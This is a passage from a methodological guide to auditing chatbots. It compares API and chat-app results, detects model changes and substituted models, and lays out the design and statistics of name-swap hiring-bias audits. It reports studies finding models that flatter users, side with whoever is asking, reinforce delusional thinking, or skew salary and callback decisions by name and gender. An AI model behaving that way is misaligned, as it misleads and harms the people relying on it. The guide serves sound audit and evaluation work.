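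They tried to keep everything else equal. They opened new accounts, gave all the accounts at each company the same subscription and settings, and rotated the runs among them. They turned off memory and personalization, and used a clean browser profile for each run and a new chat for each question. They switched off search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. They couldn't do this in Gemini, so they began every Gemini prompt, on both routes, with a request not to search the web. To keep an update from affecting only one route, their software prepared every session and then submitted the question to all of them within seconds. It didn't paste the text, because one website turned long pasted prompts into file attachments.

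According to one appendix, the stereotype questions were asked in a shared session, so later questions may have included some of the earlier conversation as context. A check with fresh chats on two systems found no significant difference.

| What the benchmark tests | Average API score | Average chat product score |
|---|---|---|
| School science | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Maths word problems | 98.7% | 97.0% |
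| Choosing how a scene continues | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| Academic subjects | 94.7% | 93.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 92.0% | 89.1% |
| Working out which of two options fits a blank | 93.8% | 88.5% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| Expert factual knowledge | 49.9% | 46.0% |
| Not siding with whoever is asking | 79.1% | 67.2% |

The systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API than in the chat product, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. All seven scored higher overall through the API, by between 1.9 and 4.6 points, but systems sometimes did better in the chat product on a particular set of questions. GPT 5.3 Instant, for example, scored 93.9% on the stereotype questions in the chat product and 91.5% through the API.

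The largest gap was in sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Each item in that benchmark paired a post about a personal dispute, written by someone in the right, with a version rewritten to put the writer in the wrong. A system failed if it sided with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on 72.6% of the pairs through the API but only 44.2% in the app, so testing only the API would have made the app seem much less sycophantic than it was.

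The chat products were also less consistent than the API. Two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time in the chat products and 96.9% through the API. An auditor therefore needs more repetitions in the chat product, where each one costs more.

Rankings also differed between the API and the app. On the fill-in-the-blank benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but lost to it by 0.7 in the app. Averaged over the nine benchmarks, the rank correlation between API and app was 0.52, where 1 means the two orders are identical and a value around 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.96 for factual knowledge, where API scores ran from about 14% to 63%, and 0.11 for academic subjects, where API scores were all within a few points of each other. When scores are that close, chance would reorder some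 of the systems even between two runs of the same API test, so the low correlations aren't entirely due to the difference between the API and the app.

### Adjusting the API to match the app

If the right settings could make the API behave like the app, auditors could have both speed and realism. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In one, they added hidden instructions to the API queries for the five systems whose instructions had leaked or been published in some form. The API's answers became less consistent, roughly matching the app's. But the average absolute accuracy gap between the API and the app barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4.

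Some of the changes behind that average were large, and they often moved the API score further from the app's. On the test of choosing how a scene continues, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 88.3% through the API and 91.3% in the app, but adding the instructions lowered its API score to 63.0%. On the sycophancy test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.2% through the API and 68.1% in the app, and the instructions raised its API score to 88.0%. So hidden instructions clearly affect results, but the available text didn't reproduce the product's behavior, and may have been incomplete or out of date.

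Changing how randomly the model picks its words made no significant difference in any of eight tests. Changing how much reasoning the model did before answering made a significant difference in one of eight. These tests covered only two benchmarks, and neither was the sycophancy benchmark, so a reasoning setting could still explain the largest gaps.

Nobody outside the companies can confirm that the app and the API were running the same model. Wang and colleagues matched them by published names and say some of the gap may come from different models behind the same name. They also used paid accounts (ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude Pro and Google AI Pro) and exam-like questions, so the gap could be larger or smaller for someone chatting on a free account. Their study is good evidence that the app and the API can give different results, but it doesn't show which layer is responsible.

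### Neither route is always worse

Treating the API as a best case is unsafe, even though it usually scored higher in that study. Kirgis and colleagues show why in their work on whether ChatGPT encourages delusions and conspiracy theories in long conversations. They took 14 opening messages, such as one from a user who thinks everyday noises are answering their thoughts, and ran each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, both in the app and through the API. This produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was willing to be led into delusional thinking. For the app conversations, research assistants copied messages between the two models by hand.

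Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviors, including flattery and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, including disagreement and suggesting outside help. Each instance counted for 1 to 3 points, depending on its strength.

| Model and route | Harmful behavior per reply | Helpful behavior per reply |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT-4o, app | 7.40 | 2.39 |
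| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| ChatGPT-5, app | 2.26 | 3.22 |

ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. An auditor using only the API would have concluded that harmful behavior was 85% lower in the newer model, but the app results show a 69% reduction. The result for ChatGPT-4o is fairly solid, but with only 14 conversations in each condition, the smaller differences for ChatGPT-5 could be due to chance.

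According to OpenAI's documentation, the API version of ChatGPT-5 in this study points to the same model that ChatGPT currently uses, so it should have matched ChatGPT about as closely as an API version can. But Kirgis and colleagues reached the API through OpenRouter, an intermediary that connects customers to many companies' models, and this could have caused some of the gap. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina stopped using OpenRouter in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) after its results differed from those of the companies' own APIs by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale.

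Scarso and colleagues asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist argument that mainstream evolutionary biology rejects. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the website but gave a score of 25 every time through the API. GPT-4.1 gave the argument an average score of 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the website, while Gemini 3 Pro later gave it 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the website. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave personality questionnaires to seven models through both the API and the chat products. Hostility scores were lower through the API, although the researchers had thought the chat products might have stronger safety restrictions.

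How much the route matters also depends on what the auditor measures. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical website, each three times in ChatGPT and three times through the API. GPT-5.3's answers averaged 377 words in ChatGPT and 268 through the API. In ChatGPT, 98% of them included a request for details or an offer of more help, compared with 71% through the API. With GPT-5.4 the difference reversed, to 67% in ChatGPT and 99% through the API.

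The medical content differed much less. For GPT-5.3, the overlap in diagnoses, tests and other clinical ideas was 65% between two answers from the same route and 62% between an answer from the app and one from the API. Findings about which conditions a chatbot mentions may therefore carry over from the API to the app better than findings about how easy its answers are to read. But two answers can mention the same conditions and disagree about how urgent they are, so this overlap does not show that the API gives the same advice as the app.

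In a name-swap audit, the *difference* between two answers needs to carry over from the API to the chat product, but the answers themselves don't. If the app's hidden instructions add $2,000 to every salary suggestion, the difference between Emily's and Lakisha's stays the same. The studies above mostly compare overall scores, which don't show whether differences carry over. The sycophancy benchmark does compare answers to two versions of a post, and it had the largest gap of the nine, so auditors shouldn't assume that they do. A sensible compromise is to run the full experiment through the API, repeat a random subset of the pairs in the chat product, and check whether changing the name has a similar effect in both.

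### When a copy is good enough

Some products, including Amazon's shopping chatbot Rufus, have no API. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) tested whether Rufus works equally well for people who write in different dialects of English. The researchers took questions that Amazon had published as suggestions or as examples of what customers asked, and used a rule-based program to rewrite them in five dialects, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They also made versions with capitals and punctuation removed and typing errors added. This produced 720 prompts, which they entered into the Amazon app by hand.

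Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the originals. One cause was that African American and Singaporean English often leave out the verb "to be". When a question about a specific product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got it wrong 6 times out of 108. When the question left it out, Rufus got it wrong 25 times out of 36, by searching for other products instead of answering.

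Harvey and colleagues then built a copy of Rufus by giving GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, Rufus's purported hidden instructions, which they had found on the web. This let them run 1,620 prompts automatically. The copy matched the real Rufus more than 90% of the time on whether it expressed uncertainty, for example by asking for more details. The copy also did worse on the minority dialects.

The agreement figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because two unrelated chatbots that were each unsure about 5% of prompts would agree 90.5% of the time by chance. The similar pattern across dialects is better evidence. But the copy had no access to Amazon's products, so the researchers couldn't check whether its answers were correct, and testing it could not have revealed the failure with the missing verb.

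Harvey and colleagues suggest that auditors consider four things before testing a copy:

- whether they could afford to test the real product, in which case they probably don't need a copy
- whether they know which model the product uses and can query it
- whether they know its hidden instructions
- whether it has other safeguards that they can't reproduce

A copy of the service probably won't be faithful without the right model or instructions. Missing safeguards are less serious, because the auditor can avoid judging whatever they affect. For example, Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot uses a calculator, so someone testing a copy without one should ignore the copy's arithmetic mistakes.

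The researchers acknowledge that Rufus was a poor candidate by these standards, because Amazon built it on its own private model. They recommend always testing some of the same prompts on the real product. Wang and colleagues tried to imitate apps using their supposed instructions and failed, which makes that check more important, even when the auditor has the right model. The check should also use the outcome that the audit will report, because agreement about uncertainty does not show that a copy makes the same mistakes.

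### When the service changes

Even the right version may soon change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that companies can swap the model behind an API address, or change its safety rules or the equipment it runs on. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API conversations from October 2025 with ones that the creator of their test had run in August, using the same 14 openings. ChatGPT-5 had shown roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior in August, but by October that ratio had roughly reversed. A difference between the two teams' setups could explain this, but that is less likely because ChatGPT-4o's results hardly changed.

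A change can also affect the chat product alone, and someone monitoring only the API would miss it. In late October 2025, Scarso and colleagues used Grok's website to ask Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, to rate the ethnonationalist argument, and the scores ranged from 10 to 92. Two weeks later, they ranged from 70 to 75. The API average was 24.8 both times. Between the two tests, Musk shared a post about an update to Grok's hidden instructions, but Scarso and colleagues found no official documentation of the update.

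*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to watch for changes to a model. Some APIs report the probability the model gave each possible next word or piece of a word, and these numbers shift when someone alters the model. The researchers checked 189 API addresses every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. Of these changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, so even an open model may change when a company hosts it. When the researchers asked two of the hosts about the changes, neither would give details.

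*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats detecting a model change as a statistical test. The auditor assumes the model has not changed and rejects that assumption only if new answers differ from old ones by more than chance would explain. The test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Asking more questions reduces these errors but costs more.

An auditor can detect some changes to the service by repeating a few prompts throughout the study. These prompts need to be close to the behavior under test, because others can miss a change. Scarso and colleagues included two control statements, one that biologists accept and one that they reject. Every model rated both correctly throughout, even while Grok's score for the ethnonationalist argument varied widely. Auditors should also mix the order of their inputs. If they send all the questions with the name Emily on Monday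 and all those with the name Lakisha on Thursday, an update on Wednesday could look like discrimination.

### Checking which model is answering

Auditors who can't afford or access an official API sometimes use a reseller, which may substitute a cheaper model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested 24 models across three of the resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a benchmark of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.8% through the official API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Auditors who used one of them could have attributed another model's mistakes to Gemini.

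Identity checks of this kind are called fingerprinting because they look for a pattern of answers distinctive to one model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses moderately obscure facts, which one model answers the same way every time but other models often answer differently. The answer can be wrong as long as it is consistent. Well-known facts, such as the height of Everest, don't distinguish between good models because they all answer correctly. If a fact is too obscure, a model may give a different answer each time.

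The method has three steps. The auditor first asks the official API to propose obscure facts with numerical answers and keeps the ones to which it gives consistent answers. The auditor then asks these questions again to see how often the official model disagrees with its earlier answers, and calculates a cautious upper limit, *p*₀, for that rate. Finally, the auditor puts the questions to the reseller. If *k* of its *n* usable answers disagree with the official ones, the test calculates

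P(*X* ≥ *k*), where *X* ~ Binomial(*n*, *p*₀)

The test calculates the probability of at least *k* disagreements if the reseller's true rate is *p*₀, and flags the reseller if that probability is below 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, disagreed with itself on 1.3% of 224 questions, which puts *p*₀ at about 4.4%. One reseller's version disagreed on 13.4% and failed, while another disagreed on 5.4%, which was close enough to *p*₀ to pass.

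Fang and colleagues tested the method by substituting 16 models for one another. They counted only substitutions by a model in the same price tier or a cheaper one, since a dishonest reseller has little reason to supply a more expensive one. The method detected all 155 of these substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of the genuine model. Sixteen tests are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%, but the method also raised none in 30 tests with different instructions and settings, or in 28 tests on a larger set of models. Once the questions are prepared, testing even GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

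A reseller that substitutes another model only some of the time is harder to catch. In simulations, the method reached a 95% detection rate once 15% to 55% of requests went to the wrong model, depending on the pair of models. In real tests of six resellers, it flagged 7 of 28 models, and six of those seven were versions of Claude. A flag shows that the answers don't match the official ones, but finding out why takes other evidence. A reseller that recognized the test questions could also send only those to the genuine model.

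Fingerprinting doesn't solve the problem of drift in a chat product. Fang and colleagues designed their test to ignore changes in instructions and settings, so that honest resellers wouldn't fail it. A company could rewrite its app's hidden instructions, as xAI reportedly did with Grok's, and the model would still pass the test.

### What to write down

Since a service may change before anyone can repeat the audit, the auditor should record enough to show exactly what they tested.

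| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Date and time of each query | ChatGPT-5's results through the API reversed between August and October 2025. |
| Exact version label | The label "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05" refers to a dated version, while "gpt-5-chat-latest" points to whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT is using. |
| Route | A reseller or other intermediary may return different answers from the official API. |
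| Account type | When Pu and colleagues collected their main data, only paying subscribers could use GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT. |
| Settings | Memory, search, added instructions and the amount of reasoning can all affect answers. |
| Region | Companies restrict or release some services by country. The wider release of ChatGPT Health in July 2026 was in the United States. |
| Full prompts and raw outputs | Other people can check the scoring or score the answers differently. |

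Raw outputs should include everything the user would have seen. Wang and colleagues saved the complete web page for each answer and extracted the text later. Pu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's copy button left out a short introduction that GPT-5.4 showed before its main answer, so they had to select the text by hand.

The record should also include errors and refusals. GPT-5.1 Chat refused to rate the ethnonationalist argument in 6 of 20 runs in November 2025. Scarso and colleagues averaged only the runs that produced a number, and they note that this makes the model look more willing to rate the argument than it was. Because they also reported the refusals, readers can account for them.

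## Building matched inputs and analysing the answers

Suppose an employer uses a language model to decide which job applicants get a phone call, and an auditor suspects that the model treats Black and white applicants differently. Two large studies tested models for this kind of bias. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call applicants with distinctively Black or distinctively white names. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five models several versions of the same résumé and asked for a salary, a list of suitable jobs and a short recommendation. The two teams made different choices at nearly every step, which helps explain why their results seem to conflict.

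### From a claim to a set of résumés

The auditor starts by writing down a claim that the answers could prove wrong. "Changing a distinctively white name to a distinctively Black one doesn't change how often the model recommends a phone call" works better than "The model isn't racist" because it specifies the change and the outcome. The auditor should also state which jobs the claim covers. Gao and colleagues tested entry-level jobs in the United States, sampled to resemble the large companies in an earlier field experiment.

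An applicant's race isn't visible to a model, so the auditor needs a cue that suggests it. Gao and colleagues used only names. Keita and colleagues argue that recruiters notice more than a name, so they also varied pronouns, a passage about affiliations and languages, and descriptive wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Combining cues makes the input more like a real application, but any of them could then cause a difference in the answers. The auditor also needs many names for each group, because a name such as Emily or Lakisha may have associations that other names for the same group don't. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names per group, each on at most 12 résumés.

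The auditor then needs many base cases, the résumés or scenarios that will carry the cues. A model might favor white names for accounting jobs and Black names for social work, so an auditor with only three base cases could find a preference in either direction, depending on the jobs chosen. Gao and colleagues used 6,006 real job postings and invented four pairs of applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender.

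Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymized résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. This is a factorial design, which tests every combination of the varied features. Researchers can use it to see whether the effect of one feature depends on another, such as whether a Black name matters more for women than for men. But the number of versions grows quickly. Three features with four options each would require 64 versions of every résumé.

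Before collecting answers, the auditor should check that the model reads the cue as intended. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group in 504 profiles. The models recognized the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions 48% of the time and the white versions 8%. When they failed, they mostly answered that they couldn't tell. Comparing Black and white applicants in this study therefore means comparing people the models recognize as Black with people whose race they mostly don't infer.

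The auditor must also check that nothing else changed. Keita and colleagues wrote a program that rejected any difference between versions outside the inserted cues. A program like this will catch a typing error but not an unintended meaning, so somebody should also read a sample of the pairs.

### Fixing the answer, the order and the plan

Gao and colleagues required a one-word answer, "yes" or "no", which is easy to count but can hide small effects. If a name makes the model slightly less likely to favour a very strong applicant, the answer will still be "yes". A salary figure can reveal smaller changes, but the auditor needs rules for answers that don't give a single figure. Keita and colleagues took the midpoint when a model gave a range, and recorded no salary when it refused or gave several competing figures. An auditor should count the missing answers for each version, because a model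 that refuses more often for one group is treating the groups differently.

Many auditors also set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to zero so that the answers vary less. Gao and colleagues did this, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless the auditor wants to study the model at that setting. At temperature zero, the model gives its most likely answer. A name that lowers the chance of a "yes" from 90% to 60% has no visible effect, while one that lowers it from 51% to 49% turns every "yes" into a "no". Miller recommends keeping the usual temperature and averaging over repeated answers.

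If a prompt contains two applicants, each should come first half the time, because models often favor the option listed first. The auditor should also shuffle the order of the queries, in case the service changes partway through the audit.

Before collecting the main data, the auditor should register the plan by depositing a dated copy with a public registry. The plan should include the exact prompts, the settings, the number of cases, the rule for invalid answers and the statistical tests. Otherwise the auditor could try many prompts and analyses and report only the one that gave a striking result, a practice known as p-hacking.

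Registration protects less against p-hacking when anyone can query the model being audited. An auditor can spend a week trying prompts, then choose the most damning one and register it as though the study had not begun. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the plan and then running it on the next suitable model that any company releases. They tested the idea on tasks with no real effect to find, such as detecting AI-written peer reviews among reviews from 2020. Prompts and settings that produced a false effect on one model failed to produce one on the next in about 73% of cases.

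This works less well for an audit of a tool that an employer is using today. The auditor can't wait for the next model, and a bias that disappears in that model may have been real in the old one. An easier precaution is to develop the prompt on some of the résumés and leave the rest untouched until the plan is registered. This guards against a prompt that happened to work on a few résumés, but not against one that distorts the model's answers to all of them.

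### Fourteen models, one yes-or-no question

Gao and colleagues measured the gap between the shares of white-named and Black-named applicants who got a "yes". The table shows eight of their 14 models.

| Model | Release | Gap in percentage points (positive favors white names) | 95% confidence interval | Pairs where only the white name got a "yes" | Pairs where only the Black name did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
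| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 | 953 | 443 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 | −0.73 to +0.02 | 1,099 | 1,183 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 | 381 | 527 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | −0.37 | −0.73 to −0.01 | 926 | 1,016 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 | −0.61 to +0.27 | 1,382 | 1,421 |
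| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 | 871 | 904 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 | 511 | 895 |

Only pairs in which the two decisions differ affect the gap. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 953 of the 24,024 pairs differ in one direction and 443 in the other, so the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, checks whether a split is more uneven than coin flips would produce, and this one clearly is.

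GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favored white names. Nine of the 13 newer models favored Black names by a statistically significant margin, and the other four showed no clear gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested favored women. Claude 3 Haiku favored women the most, by 5.80 points.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. The evidence that newer models don't share GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for white names is strong, at least for this prompt. But GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023, so the study can't show that its whole generation favored white applicants. They suspect that companies changed the later stage of training, which shapes how models behave. That is plausible, but the models' answers to résumés can't confirm it.

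They also say that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among human employers in a large field experiment. Keita and colleagues give the gap in the same experiment as 2.1 points, which would make the model about as biased as the employers.

The average gap between two groups can be small even when a model treats many matched applicants differently. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two applicants in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total, but it favored each group about equally often. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of how names affect AI summaries of résumés, calls this pattern "symmetric instability", as distinct from bias in one direction. The pattern may still be unfair to individual applicants. But Gao and colleagues didn't measure how often a model changed its answer to an identical résumé, so some of the 2,803 differences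 may have nothing to do with the names.

### Taking a bundle of cues apart

Keita and colleagues asked each of the five models to act once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior hiring expert, which made ten combinations of model and role. In all ten, the male version of a résumé got a higher average salary estimate than the female version, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

The male and female versions differed in their descriptive wording as well as in their names, titles and pronouns. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers tested 300 résumés on four models, combining a male or female name line (including the title and pronouns) with wording coded as male or female in all four possible ways. The table gives the results for the regular recruiter.

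| Model | Effect of a male name line | Effect of male-coded wording | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

The two effects add up to the total because the design includes every combination. A company that hid applicants' names from DeepSeek would remove over half of the gap, but with GPT-4o-mini it might remove none. The wording matters to real applicants only if men and women describe themselves in these ways. Keita and colleagues had a language model write the phrases to match stereotypes and did not check how human readers saw them, so the size of the wording effect is weak evidence about real résumés.

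They also sent some identical prompts twice, to see how much the answers varied when nothing had changed. When GPT-4o-mini listed five suitable jobs for the male and female versions of a résumé, the overlap between the lists was only 0.527, where 1 would mean identical lists. Two lists for the *same* version had a similar overlap, 0.517. This comparison used only eight résumés, but without it an auditor could easily have mistaken ordinary inconsistency for bias caused by the name.

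### Why name-swap studies disagree

GPT-4o-mini recommended a phone call for women 1.85 percentage points more often than for men in one study, and suggested salaries about 1% higher for men in the other. Both results can be correct, because a model can invite more women to interviews and still suggest paying them less. The studies also used different cues for gender. Changing only the name line produced no clear salary gap, and the estimate slightly favored women, so the apparent preference for men may come from the wording.

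The method of scoring can matter as much as the cue. In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) changed names and schools on résumés and had 12 models rate each applicant from 1 to 10. They reported no clear gender or racial bias in GPT-3.5-turbo, the model with the clearest preference for white men in Gao and colleagues' audit. But a name can change a few borderline decisions without moving many scores by a whole point. Their regression also used an L1 penalty, which sets small effects to exactly zero, so a zero in their results doesn't establish that there was no effect.

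Iso and colleagues found more bias related to education than to race or gender. Some of the schools they used were historically Black colleges or women's colleges, so a school can also be a cue to race or gender. An auditor who swaps only names would miss any bias triggered by the school.

Results also depend on the rest of the prompt. According to Keita and colleagues, a 2024 study by Haozhe An and colleagues found that acceptance rates varied across 820 prompt templates. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 points in favor of Black and female candidates after adding realistic hiring details. None of these studies can therefore establish whether language models in general are biased against women in hiring.

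### Measuring an effect in dollars

A gap of two percentage points is hard to picture. It can also mislead when a model's answer is "yes" for nearly everyone, because even a strong cue can then change the rate only slightly. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), an audit of AI shopping assistants, avoids both problems by expressing each effect as a difference in price.

Researchers showed a model two products matched on price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence such as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" to one of them. At equal prices, GPT-4o recommended the product with that sentence every time. They then raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. This took a premium of about 13%, so the sentence was worth about $17 on a $130 item.

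Each product came first in half the trials and appeared with the sentence in half the trials. Balancing the order mattered because GPT-4o chose the first product in 56.3% of trials overall, and in about 65% when the sentence had little influence.

Varying prices showed differences between phrases that did not show up in choice rates at equal prices, and sometimes reversed their ranking. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose a product marked "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time, but it stopped choosing that product once it cost 1.6% more. It chose a product with the sentence "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over one with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" only 72% of the time, but still chose it at least half the time until it cost 22.3% more.

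The dollar figure also depends on how strongly the model responds to price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some products at more than double the price of the alternative, mainly because price barely affected its choices. Buecheler and colleagues therefore recommend measuring each model's price sensitivity separately and warn against ranking models by the premium alone.

An auditor of résumé screening could use the same method by adding years of experience to one of two applicants until the model was equally likely to choose either. A result such as "a Black applicant needs an extra year of experience" would mean more to most readers than a gap in callback rates.

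Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials but used only six pairs of products in each of two categories, headphones and coffee machines. The premium for the best-seller sentence ranged from 10% for one pair of headphones to over 26% for another. More trials on the same six pairs would measure those premiums more precisely but would not show the premium for a seventh pair.

### Why repeated runs are not new cases

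The same limit applies to résumés. Suppose an auditor writes 50 hiring scenarios, makes two versions of each that differ only in the applicant's name, and runs each version 20 times, for 2,000 queries in total. About half of the answers are "yes". The true effect of the name varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

The auditor wants the standard error of the average difference, which measures how far the estimate would typically be from the truth if someone repeated the study with new scenarios. It has two sources:

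- **Differences between scenarios.** The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it is 0.20² = 0.04.
- **Randomness in the answers.** A yes-or-no answer with a 50% chance of "yes" has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Averaging 20 runs reduces this to 0.25 / 20 = 0.0125. Each difference involves two such averages, so the variances add up to 0.025.

Each scenario's measured difference therefore has a variance of 0.04 + 0.025 = 0.065, and the auditor averages 50 of them:

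standard error = √((0.04 + 0.025) / 50) = 0.036

An auditor who treats all 2,000 answers as independent would compare two groups of 1,000 and get a standard error of √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) = 0.022. If the measured difference were 6 points, this auditor would report a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 10 points and conclude that the service is biased. The correct interval runs from about −1 to 13 points, so the true average difference could be zero.

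| Design | Queries | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 scenarios, 20 runs per version | 2,000 | 0.036 |
| 50 scenarios, 40 runs per version | 4,000 | 0.032 |
| 100 scenarios, 20 runs per version | 4,000 | 0.025 |
| 50 scenarios, unlimited runs | unlimited | 0.028 |

Doubling the number of scenarios reduces the error more than repeating the original 50 any number of times, because repeat runs reduce only the randomness in the answers and leave the error of 0.04.

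The smaller figure, 0.022, measures only how precisely the auditor has estimated the average effect in these 50 scenarios. That may be enough if they are the only scenarios of interest, such as an employer's 50 standard job descriptions, but it is the wrong figure for a claim about hiring in general.

The auditor can also use this calculation to plan the size of the audit. With 50 scenarios and 20 runs, the audit has an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of about 10 points. To detect a 5-point difference as reliably, the auditor would need about 200 scenarios. Miller recommends doing this calculation in advance, since it may show that the study isn't worth running at its planned size.

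Treating answers to the same prompt as independent is a common mistake, and the resulting error can be large. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of whether Google's Gemini models flatter users, collected 8,830 answers to 350 prompts. Its statistical tests treated the answers as independent, though the paper also includes a correction for this. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171. With about 25 answers per prompt, this inflates the variance by a factor of roughly 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.171, or about 5. The 8,830 answers therefore held only as much information as about 1,716 independent ones, and the published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main findings still held because the effects were large.

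Small effects are less likely to survive correction. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested how models answered survey questions for people with different biographies. The effects of ideology held up after a similar correction, but several small effects of race and age didn't.

Changing a few words in a scenario doesn't necessarily create a new case. A program can turn one scenario into a hundred by swapping the job title, but the hundred will share whatever is peculiar about the original. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) tested models on 6,684 pairs of scenarios made from 115 templates, and grouped the pairs by template when calculating uncertainty.

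### Treating scenarios as a sample

The simplest correct analysis calculates one difference for each scenario and then works only with those 50 numbers. If some scenarios have missing answers or the design has several features, the auditor can use a mixed-effects model instead:

answer = average + effect × version + scenario's own level + scenario's own effect × version + noise

Here "version" is 0 for one name and 1 for the other. The scenario's own level accounts for some applicants being stronger than others. The scenario's own effect allows the name to matter more in some scenarios than in others. Statisticians call both random effects because the model treats the scenarios as a random sample from a larger set that the auditor could have written.

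Auditors often include each scenario's own level but leave out its own effect. In the worked example, this would omit the 0.20 and bring the standard error back down to about 0.022. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives sample code with only the levels, but advises considering adding the effects when the condition varies within an item, as it does in every matched-pair audit.

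No formula can make the scenarios representative. If the auditor wrote all 50 about office jobs, the standard error measures the uncertainty for similar office jobs, not for nursing.

### Correcting for many tests

With the usual 5% significance threshold, a test on an unbiased model has a 5% chance of reporting bias. An auditor who runs one independent test on each of 14 unbiased models has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁴).

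The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 14 models a result must have a p-value below 0.05 / 14 = 0.0036. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no true difference. In Gao and colleagues' audit, two of the nine race gaps in favor of Black names missed this threshold, those of Grok-4.1-fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini-2.5-flash (p = 0.041). The other seven met it, so the main finding didn't change.

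Bonferroni becomes very strict with hundreds of tests. Keita and colleagues ran 555 salary tests for each of two roles, and about 28 per role would have been significant by chance if nothing had any effect. They used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false alarms to at most 5% of the reported findings on average. It ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank × 0.05 / *m*, and accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. An auditor exploring where a bias might lie can accept a few false alarms, but one who plans to accuse a particular company should probably use Bonferroni.

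Neither correction helps if the auditor ran 500 tests and reported only 20, which is another reason to register the analysis. Keita and colleagues also repeated their salary analysis 48 ways, varying the rules for extreme or unclear answers, and the average salary was higher for the male version every time.

### When a test finds nothing

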